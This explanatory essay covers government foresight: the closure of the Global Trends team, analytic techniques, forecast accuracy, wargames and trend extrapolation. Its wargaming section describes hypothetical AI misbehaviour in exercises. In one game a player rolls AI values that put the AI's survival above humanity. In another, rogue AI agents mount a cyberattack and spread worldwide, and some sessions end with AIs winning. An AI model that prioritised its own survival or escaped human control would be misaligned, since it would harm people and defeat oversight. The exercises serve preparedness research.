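In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the team within the council that produced *Global Trends*, and rejected its draft of the next edition. In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI accuses the team of breaking professional standards to promote a political agenda opposed to the president's priorities. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials thought the report's treatment of climate change was the problem, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda. Outsiders would need to see the draft to judge whether ODNI's accusation is true.

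Earlier editions had also been awkward for presidents. *The United States' difficulty in accepting multipolarity*, published by the EU Institute for Security Studies, notes that from 2004 the series openly discussed the relative decline of the United States, while the Obama administration tried to avoid the subject in public.

The council survived the closure of its futures team, but it lost many of its staff in 2026. Griffin recounts in *Estimating the estimators* that Gabbard resigned in May and that several senior council members reportedly left in June under her temporary replacement, Bill Pulte. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a "whole-scale hollowing out" of the council. Jay Clayton took over as director on 3 August (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026). An official told KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, that the council was "severely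 understaffed".

The annual threat assessment continues, but it deals mainly with the next year. The Center for Climate & Security (2026) argues that the cuts leave the government less able to analyse future trends, including AI. A later president could revive *Global Trends*, but would have to hire a new team first.

### Techniques meant to prevent surprise

*Global Trends* looked unusually far ahead. Most intelligence papers deal with the near future, which poses a different problem for analysts because it usually resembles the present. Bobby W. (2019) argues in *The Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's own journal, that analysts are good at extending the present but do no better than "throwing darts" when something breaks the pattern. In 1983 a panel reviewed the agencies' judgements before major surprises. It blamed the worst errors on forecasts of a single outcome, which it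 attributed to a "prejudice toward continuity".

After the agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, they put much more effort into "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures that make analysts write down their reasoning and consider other possibilities. Four of them deal with surprise, and the Russian troop buildup near Ukraine in January 2022 illustrates how each could work.

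In a key assumptions check, analysts list the beliefs that their judgement depends on and ask what would follow if each were false. Many Europeans assumed that Vladimir Putin would consider a full-scale war too damaging to start. Writing down that assumption would have shown how much their judgement depended on it.

In an analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts compare each piece of evidence with every explanation. The Russian troops near Ukraine's border, for example, might have been there for an exercise, a bluff or an invasion. The number of troops fitted all three explanations, so it did little to distinguish between them. Reports that Russia had moved blood supplies to the border were more useful, because blood spoils within weeks and an exercise or a bluff needs little of it. Analysts then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is not always the one with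 the most evidence for it.

The procedure does not produce a probability. Suppose an analyst initially put the chance of invasion at 20%, and thought blood supplies would appear before 80% of invasions but only 10% of exercises and bluffs. Seeing blood supplies would raise that estimate to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. An analyst who began at 2% would reach only 14% with the same evidence.

Analysts who use the alternative futures method write several scenarios, much as Shell did. Indicators are signs that analysts choose in advance and check for regularly, such as field hospitals or the departure of diplomats' families. Bobby W. warns that scenarios without indicators or relative probabilities only confuse policymakers.

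### Do the techniques work?

Nobody has shown that they reliably make intelligence more accurate. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report from 2016, found that no agency they studied routinely measured the effects. They found only a few relevant experiments, with mixed results:

- In 2000 a military intelligence college reported two experiments on structured hypothesis testing. Accuracy improved markedly in one and hardly changed in the other.
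- In 2004 the MITRE Corporation tested the analysis of competing hypotheses. It reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no intelligence background.
- Academic studies of devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the group, found that they sometimes made the group more confident in its original view.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that writing scenarios made predictions worse, though agencies use scenarios to prepare for several outcomes rather than to predict which one will happen.

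Artner and colleagues then read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Only 18 showed any sign of using the techniques, including two that confined them to a box or an appendix. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while most of the others assumed that current trends would continue. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the techniques, because the reviewers judged the papers by professional standards and did not check whether their forecasts came true. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many plausible outcomes, in which case the topic would explain the wider range. In one batch, most of the papers with scenarios gave no concrete indicators for telling which scenario was unfolding.

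Peter Mattis makes a different objection in War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, which is that analysts cannot learn from a generic procedure how a foreign political system works or how far to trust a report from inside it. That seems right, and it may help explain why professionals gained nothing in the MITRE experiment, though they may simply have had less bias to remove.

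A broader review, fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, found strong evidence for training people to make probability forecasts, much of it from tournaments such as the one Mellers and colleagues studied. It found little evidence for scenarios and related methods, mainly because the people who use them have shown little interest in testing them. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose using probability forecasts and scenario methods together.

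### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

The best evidence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division later recorded what had happened.

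Of the 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.148 on the scale from 0 to 2. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.48. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts.

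The analysts were too cautious. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and events they called 25% likely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes tried replacing 75% with 90%, 90% with 100%, and so on, with matching changes at the low end. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they chose the correction after seeing the results, and they warn other agencies against copying it. It would also be a bad habit for anyone worried about surprise, because a forecast of 100% treats the event as certain.

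Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing the Canadian analysts with the experts in Tetlock's study. The analysts wrote their own forecasts, while researchers set the questions for Tetlock's experts, so the analysts may have had an easier task. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, replied with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. Calibration was again very good, and the forecasts that agencies highlighted as key judgements did as well as the rest.

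Excluding vague forecasts may also have made the score look better. Mandel and Barnes had left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, and all those that used words such as "could" instead of a number. When they put the forecasts with unclear outcomes back with partial marks, the score worsened only to 0.18. When they instead counted the vaguely worded forecasts as 50%, it worsened to about 0.19.

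These results provide little evidence about how well agencies could anticipate transformative AI. The Canadian forecasts covered at most about a year, while *Global Trends* looked 15 to 20 years ahead. Correctly forecasting no change also counted as a success, so the overall score does not measure how well the analysts anticipated sharp changes. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) points out that most other agencies don't track their accuracy, so they could not produce such a score.

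Analysts removed the numerical probabilities from the finished reports, so even readers within the Canadian government never saw them. Probabilities expressed in words are easier to misread. In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had a "fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

### Failing to imagine and failing to act

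An event can surprise a government because nobody thought of it, because analysts thought of it and judged it unlikely, or because leaders did not act on a good warning. Scenarios mainly help analysts imagine events they would otherwise miss. They could have filled a gap like the absence of AI from the 2008 list of technologies.

Scenarios would have helped less in September 1962, because American analysts had already considered whether the Soviet Union would put offensive weapons in Cuba. They misjudged the probability, concluding that it would not when the missiles were already arriving. The Washington Times (2012) lists this among the agencies' famous errors.

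Covid-19 was mostly a failure to act on warnings. The National Intelligence Council had been describing pandemics since at least 2004, and in 2019, months before Covid-19 emerged, an international board that monitors preparedness warned that the world was not ready for one. According to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026), the board still finds preparedness fragile, although governments know far more than they did. Germany likewise received warnings from its eastern neighbours before Russia invaded Ukraine. *Foresight Myths, Debunked* (2025), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, compares those warnings to the ignored prophecies of Cassandra.

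Governments receive many warnings and cannot prepare for everything, so ignoring one is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a pandemic has a 3% chance of starting in any year and would cost $10 trillion, and preparation would halve the damage. Preparation is then worth up to $150 billion a year, but only $5 billion if the chance is 0.1%. *Global Trends* told officials that a pandemic could happen, but gave no probability for them to use in this calculation.

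Outsiders often can't tell which failure occurred. In March 2026 the *Washington Post* revealed a council assessment that even a large-scale American assault was unlikely to remove Iran's government. Griffin notes that the administration would not say whether President Trump had received it before ordering an attack. Trump may have rejected the assessment, ignored it or never seen it.

Governments can at least make warnings harder to overlook. Meyer, in *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact*, recommends learning from Finland, which has built foresight into its political process. Each Finnish government must send parliament a report on the long-term future, and a permanent parliamentary committee writes a response.

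## Wargames and role-play

The academics who reviewed *Global Trends* suggested adding wargames. In a written scenario, one author or team decides what every government and company does, whereas in a wargame different people decide for different actors. Many wargames are not about war, so organisers often call them tabletop exercises or crisis simulations.

### The parts of a wargame

Designers begin by choosing a question narrow enough to play. *Wargaming Approaches for Varied Warfighting Functions* (2026) describes the work of three designers who build wargames for the US government at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). Their clients often want one game to cover everything. But a game about supplying an army can't also model combat in detail, because players stop paying attention if they have to sit through an hour of rules. Some questions don't suit a game. An intelligence agency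 can use a game to explore how it would support a military command in a crisis, but analysts have to work out the staffing and budget separately.

Each player then gets a role, often with aims and information that the other players can't see. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, re-enacted a nurses' pay dispute with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, and gave each player only one role description. In the AI Futures Project's game, the person playing the AI rolls dice to determine the AI's values. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes rolling values that put the AI's own survival above doing what was right for humanity.

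The designer also writes the starting situation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency game, in which players take the parts of the US president's senior national security advisers. At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Starting situations need checking, because much of what happens in a game depends on them. In *Science-Based Scenario Design*, Heath and Lane (2019) found that defence planning scenarios often rest on unsupported assumptions and opaque methods.

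In each turn, players hear what has happened, discuss it and decide what to do. In Adler's game, a turn lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. Robot Insurgency takes two hours and has two turns, set a week apart. In the second turn, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread through computer systems worldwide. The designers write both turns in advance, so players never find out whether their first advice would have worked. In this respect, the game is closer to a guided discussion than to a full wargame.

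When moves have consequences, an umpire has to decide what they are. IDA's designers often run a computer model before the game, turn its results into a table of possible outcomes, and roll dice to pick one. If the model gives a missile strike a 40% chance of sinking an aircraft carrier, the strike succeeds on a roll of 13 or more on a twenty-sided die. The players decide to send the carrier within range, but the designer's 40% and the die roll determine whether it sinks, so a sinking doesn't mean the players have discovered that carriers are vulnerable.

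A debrief follows the last turn. In Robot Insurgency, the facilitator asks players to reassess their first decisions, and sometimes to work out what could have prevented the crisis. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs. Before drawing conclusions, they need to separate what the players did from what the designer put in.

| Game | Put in by the designers | Supplied by the players |
|---|---|---|
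| Nurses' pay dispute | The roles, the list of possible settlements, and a rule that a mediator steps in after 30 minutes without a deal | The bargaining and the settlement |
| Robot Insurgency | The attack, the uncertainty about who did it, and the news in the second turn | Advice to the president, and the plans and information that players wished they had |
| AI Futures Project game | How fast AI improves, and the range of values the AI might have | What governments, companies and the AI do |

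### Predicting decisions by acting them out

The best quantitative evidence on role-play comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, who tested whether people could predict how real conflicts had ended. Green's 2002 study combined new experiments with earlier ones by Armstrong and covered six conflicts: artists seeking money from their government, a manufacturer proposing a distribution deal, American football players demanding a share of revenue, a steel company's board divided over an investment, a drug company whose product was under attack, and the nurses' dispute.

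Everyone received a description of a conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions. Green and Armstrong disguised some of the cases, and hardly anyone recognised them. There were three groups:

- 290 people, mostly students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. They made 207 forecasts.
- 21 game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, did the same by email and made 99 forecasts.
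- 933 people, also mostly students, acted out the conflicts in small groups. Whatever decision a group reached counted as its forecast, which gave 158 forecasts.

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
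| Steel investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The unaided judges did about as well as chance, and the role-players were right more than twice as often. Armstrong wrote in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that he had worked on forecasting since 1960 and had never seen another method produce such large improvements.

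The game theorists' lead over the unaided judges depends on the drug company case. Without it, they average 28% correct, against 27% for the unaided judges and 28% for random choice. That case was unusual because all the roles were members of the company's board and nobody represented the consumers. Green suggests that game theory may work better when decision-makers pursue their own interests and don't have to bargain face to face.

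Some game theorists might fairly have complained that the conflicts in the earlier research didn't suit their methods. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) therefore kept five of those conflicts and added three of types that game theorists preferred. The game theorists still got only 31% right, compared with 32% for students using their own judgement and 62% for role-players.

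Students playing nurses and managers can predict a settlement better than experts because each side's reactions come from different people. A lone judge has to imagine what one side will demand, how the other will react, and what the first will do next. Taking a role also gives people some of the biases of the real parties. Green cites an experiment in which people learned which side's lawyer they would play, then read the same account of a legal dispute. The two sides disagreed about what a fair judgment would be.

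### How far to trust these results

Green's study covers only six conflicts. Its statistical tests count every forecast as a separate piece of evidence, but 83 of the 158 role-plays re-enacted the same drug company's decision, so it is safer to count by conflict. Role-players forecast better than unaided students in all six, which would happen by luck one time in 64 (0.5⁶) if the methods were equally good. They beat game theorists in five of the six, and a result at least that good would happen by luck about one time in nine. The evidence that role-play beats students' unaided guesses is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats game theorists' forecasts, though the follow-up study supports both.

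The study also tested game theory only indirectly, through forecasts by game theorists who may have applied little of it. Green emailed 558 game theorists and got forecasts from 21, who spent an average of about 40 minutes on each conflict. Economics students rated their explanations for signs that they had applied game theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. Green replies that a manager who hires a game theorist gets whatever the game theorist does. That is reasonable from the manager's point of view, but it leaves open how accurately a careful mathematical model would have predicted the outcomes.

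Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, found biases in the design but argued that they favoured the game theorists, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger. He and his colleagues had collected most of the role-play data, so he was not an outside critic.

Hindsight is a more serious worry. Whoever describes a finished conflict knows how it ended and may include the facts that turned out to matter. This probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups, because they all read the same descriptions. But it could make all of them look better than they would in a live conflict, where nobody has yet picked out the relevant facts or written a short list of outcomes that includes the right one.

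The first study also had no experts on the conflicts themselves. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's thesis, includes them. Experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time. Forecasters who used structured analogies, which means listing similar past conflicts and checking how those ended, were right 45% of the time. Role-play was again the most accurate method, at 62%.

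Role-play is also cheap. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, with 40 of those hours spent writing the description. In five of his six conflicts, a manager who ran the role-play several times and took the majority result would have predicted the outcome correctly.

Role-play predicts one decision by a few parties, but a scenario about transformative AI contains many decisions in a row. If role-players get each one right 62% of the time, and their errors are independent, they get five in a row right only 9% of the time (0.62⁵). Role-play might help a regulator predict how an AI company would respond to a particular demand. It can't predict when AI will be able to do a scientist's job, because that isn't a decision anyone makes.

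Managers also have to believe the result. In 1999, executives at the New Zealand power company Contact Energy played their competitors in a series of electricity-trading simulations. The players' behaviour differed so much from what the executives expected of the market that the executives ignored the results. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future" and that the company had suffered for ignoring it.

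### Military and pandemic games

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played well over a hundred games of a war with Japan. In early games the American fleet sailed straight across the Pacific to the Philippines and arrived too weak to win. By the mid-1930s, players were capturing islands and building bases on the way, which is roughly how the United States later fought. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said afterwards that nothing in the war had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. He overstated how well the games had anticipated the war, since Pearl Harbor was also a surprise, and with so many games, some were bound to resemble the real war. The change of plan is better evidence that the games were useful, because officers made it after the direct route had failed repeatedly.

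Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats, and the umpires ruled that he had sunk 16 ships. The organisers refloated the fleet because thousands of troops were waiting to train and couldn't do so without it. They also restricted what Van Riper could do next, and he stepped down in protest. The organisers later presented the exercise as support for the military's new ideas about fighting, but the American victory is poor evidence for those ideas because it came after the umpires' ruling had been reversed.

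*Role Playing*, a chapter on the method, retells the journalist David Halberstam's account of a Vietnam War game in which senior American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing would be better than either. President Johnson and his advisers ignored these findings and chose limited bombing, which failed.

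The US health department ran Crimson Contagion in 2019. In the exercise, a new influenza from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Covid-19 appeared a few months later and killed more than a million Americans. The designers chose the disease and the death toll, and a pandemic was an obvious choice, so the resemblance is less informative than what the players did. Federal agencies couldn't agree on who was in charge, states were unsure how to ask for equipment, and the country couldn't make enough protective gear quickly. All three problems returned in the spring of 2020. The department's draft report had described them in October 2019. That left little time to fix a supply chain, but deciding who was in charge would have taken less time.

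### Games about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is one of the oldest games about advanced AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form role-play, and its designers gave it firmer rules a year later. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build transformative AI. In about four years from September 2020, the facilitators ran 43 games totaling almost 200 hours, which is a lot for this field. But the designers built the game to simulate a race, so players racing in it is little evidence that governments and companies would race under other rules.

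RAND's Robot Insurgency is one of a set of games, each about a different AI crisis. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its staff have run hundreds of sessions. They ran Robot Insurgency four times in 2025, with 50 players in all. Seven were current or former senior US officials and ten were government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and similar organisations, so two-thirds of the players did much the same kind of work as the designers.

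The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the cyberattack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't do all of these, so they looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

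Smith and colleagues sensibly conclude that governments need to be able to trace such attacks quickly. But the designers had written a first turn in which nobody knew who was responsible, and had listed that uncertainty among the decisions players would face, so the players could be expected to discuss it. The conflict between the possible responses is a more useful finding, because the players worked that out themselves.

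The starting situation also influenced players in other RAND games. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants responded to a virus designed with AI and released by accident. Their top priority was better disease surveillance, whereas the Robot Insurgency players wanted backup systems for infrastructure and a way to analyse AI models quickly. Players tend to ask for whatever would have helped in the crisis they have just played through, so a government can't use their answers to decide whether cyberdefence or disease surveillance deserves more money.

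Players' existing beliefs matter too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND game called Two Moonshots, in which players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how each defined artificial general intelligence (AGI). Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

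*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer game, played by senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in sessions of 15 to 20. The officials acted as the cabinet of a government that had funded a national AI model, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards, and the cabinet lost most of its means of control.

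The officials spent time arguing over whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. The American players in Robot Insurgency had likewise noted that most AI expertise, and much of the information they would need, was in the private sector. A government can check this kind of finding without running another game, for example by counting the staff who can evaluate an AI model.

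The AI Futures Project's game covers a longer period, with about a dozen players. In the session Adler joined, they included a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. AI improved at the pace set out in *AI 2027*. The team also used wargames when writing *AI 2027*, so the game isn't independent evidence that AI will improve that fast. Adler, who played the AI, points out that a real superintelligence could probably think of better plans than his.

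The team has also tried other starting situations. In one session, an unusually capable and worried US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the unusually capable and worried government was China's, but it had only about nine months before superintelligence, and the AIs won easily. The US may have more power than China to stop an AI race, or the players and dice may have made the difference, and two sessions are too few to separate these explanations.

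### Why repeated games don't give probabilities

The designers warn against treating a game as a prediction. IDA's designers stress that the result of one game does not indicate what will happen. Rich Girven of RAND says the goal of its AI games is preparedness rather than prediction. Smith and colleagues say they need many more runs of each scenario before they can judge which policies are best.

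More runs would reduce the role of chance. If half of all possible groups would make a certain choice, there is a 1 in 16 chance (0.5⁴) that all four groups in a study make it. Over 40 runs, a unanimous result would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The designers would also have to stop adjusting the game between runs. RAND's designers made such adjustments to Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion.

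Running the same wargame a thousand times would only show how often people like its players make a given choice in a situation the designer stipulated. Estimating the probability of a disaster would also require the chance of that situation arising. If 75% of groups mishandled a rogue AI, and the chance of facing one in a given year were 2%, the chance of a mishandled one would be 1.5%. At best, the game can be used to estimate only the 75%. Even that estimate is doubtful if the players are mostly analysts who share the designers' view of AI, since the officials in a real crisis may not share it.

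AI models could make it affordable to run a wargame many times. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies, on how people and conversational AI can work together. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes a November 2025 test in which an off-the-shelf AI system played the adversary against defence attachés from NATO countries in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The organisers wanted to find out whether the AI could behave credibly as a state, not to assess the attachés.

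The experts in Green's research were usually wrong, so looking credible to experts is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. A thousand games between copies of one model would show precisely how often that model behaves in a given way, but governments might behave differently. To check, researchers could test the model on real conflicts with known outcomes, as Green tested his students. They would have to choose conflicts that ended after the model was trained, since its training data might otherwise include the outcomes.

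## How trend extrapolation works and how accurate it has been

Trend extrapolation is easier to test than wargaming. Anyone with forty years of price data can set aside the last twenty years, fit a line to the first twenty, and compare its forecast with the actual prices. Researchers call this hindcasting and have done it for dozens of technologies, including transistors and milk.

### Drawing the line

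Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the price of solar panels as about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. On an ordinary graph, the price drops steeply and then looks almost flat, which makes it hard to see whether it is still falling. A log scale shows the later declines clearly because equal distances on it represent equal percentage changes. A price that falls by the same percentage every year follows the first equation below, and taking natural logarithms turns that equation into a straight line with slope μ.

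- p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)
- ln p(t) = ln p(0) + μt

The forecaster estimates the slope and extends the line. The simplest way to estimate it is to join the first point to the last, which gives (ln 0.82 − ln 1,910) ÷ 57 = −0.136. The price therefore fell by about 13% a year and halved roughly every five years. Ten more years at that rate would bring it to $0.21. But since 1980 the price has fallen by only about 10% a year, and a line with that slope gives about $0.30, so the forecaster has to choose which period to use.

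Forecasters must also choose whether to start from the trend line or from the latest data point. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from all the points. Solar prices had recently risen above their trend, so the forecast showed a sudden drop back to the line in its first year. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest price instead and found that this made short-range forecasts more accurate.

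### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture, replaces time with experience. Each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, cuts the unit cost by the same percentage:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

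If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost per unit by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8, a 20% fall. A factory that has made 1,000 aircraft must make another 1,000 to get the next 20% fall, and 2,000 more to get the one after that.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart when cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production of solar panels doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by about 7% every year, and a constant yearly percentage fall is also what Moore's law predicts. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry they studied.

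The laws make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If panel production began doubling every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall twice as fast (on the log scale), while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar power needs to know which is right. Past data can be misleading, because cheaper panels also sell better, so falling costs may be causing the extra production.

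The Second World War provides a better test, because governments ordered aircraft and tanks out of need, whatever the price. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of wartime production which found that stimulating demand lowered prices, as Wright's law predicts. The same study found that a plain exponential trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law.

Forecasting with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from roughly $3,800 to $300 in 2040. That projection assumes that payload to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average since 2010. The study also found that each doubling has reduced costs by more since about 2010 than it did before, so forecasters have to decide whether to use the earlier rate of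 decline or the faster one.

### Why nobody can see the ceiling coming

No technology can supply more than 100% of a market, so exponential growth in its share must end. Forecasters often use an S-curve instead, which rises slowly, speeds up, and then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic function:

share(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term is far larger than 1, so the formula is approximately L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth. Data from this period can be used to estimate k and the product L × e^(−kt₀), but not L and t₀ separately, because a high ceiling reached late can give the same product as a low ceiling reached early.

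The table shows three technologies that each start with 0.1% of a market and at first double every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 0.80% | 0.79% | 0.77% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 12.8% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| 10 | Impossible | 50.6% | 16.7% |

In year 3, the second and third technologies differ by less than 3%, so one bad month of sales would hide the difference. By year 10, one is three times as big as the other.

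Fitting an S-curve too early can be as bad as ignoring the ceiling on growth. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) used data up to 2015 to forecast the shares of the world's electricity that onshore wind and solar panels would supply in 2023.

| Method | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic S-curve | 5% | 1.5% |
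| Their own model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| What happened | 7% | 5.3% |

The exponential curve's forecast for solar was more than double the true figure, and the S-curve's was less than a third of it. In many countries, growth slows and then picks up again after a change in policy, but an S-curve fitted during the slowdown projects that growth will level off for good. The researchers' model combines the growth patterns of many countries, including some with more than one spurt. It did much better, but they tried several versions and kept the one that performed best for each technology, so the real test will be how well it predicts the years after 2023.

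### How quickly the range widens

A line without a range gives a planner no idea how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond get the range by treating progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the log of the cost moves by a fixed amount (the drift, μ) plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks have an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, and their effects last. If a shortage of silicon pushes prices up by 20% this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. In the older approach, costs scatter around a fixed line, so a bad year doesn't affect costs in later years.

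Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. There are two sources of error:

1. The future shocks add up. Each has variance K², so τ of them have variance K² × τ.
2. The estimated slope is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has variance K² ÷ m. The forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, and so multiplies its variance by τ², giving K² × τ² ÷ m.

Past and future shocks are independent in this simple version, so the two variances add:

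error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when τ exceeds m. So when a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated slope is a bigger concern than future random shocks.

Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 for solar panels from 33 yearly changes up to 2013. A forecast for 2030 is 17 years ahead, so the bracket is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8, and the standard deviation is 0.15 × √25.8 = 0.76. The central forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or 15 cents a watt. The range meant to contain the true price 95% of the time is about 3 to 67 cents.

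If the noise stays the same, the 95% range quickly becomes too wide to be useful as the record gets shorter. The upper and lower ends of the range are the central forecast multiplied and divided by the number in the table.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 19 | 5.3 |

With five years of data, as with many AI trends, a forecast of $1 in twenty years means somewhere between 5 cents and $19. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats K as known, and five changes are too few to measure it well.

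The ranges also have to be wider because when costs fall unusually fast one year, they tend to do so the next year too. Allowing for this nearly doubles the long-range variance. It widens the solar range for 2030 to between 2 cents and $1.13, and raises the chance that panels would be no cheaper than in 2013 from about 1% to 5%.

### Testing the lines on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast every later year for which they had data. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, and using more past data made them smaller.

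The match between predicted and actual errors is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the strength of the runs (0.63 on a scale where 0 means no runs) to produce it. When they estimated the strength directly from the price series, they got about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. Still, the single value of 0.63 made the errors match at nearly all of the 20 horizons, which would have been unlikely if the formula were wrong.

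Nagy and colleagues had earlier compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual production alone did worse at short-range forecasts. A formula combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. There was so little data that its extra parameter had mostly fitted noise.

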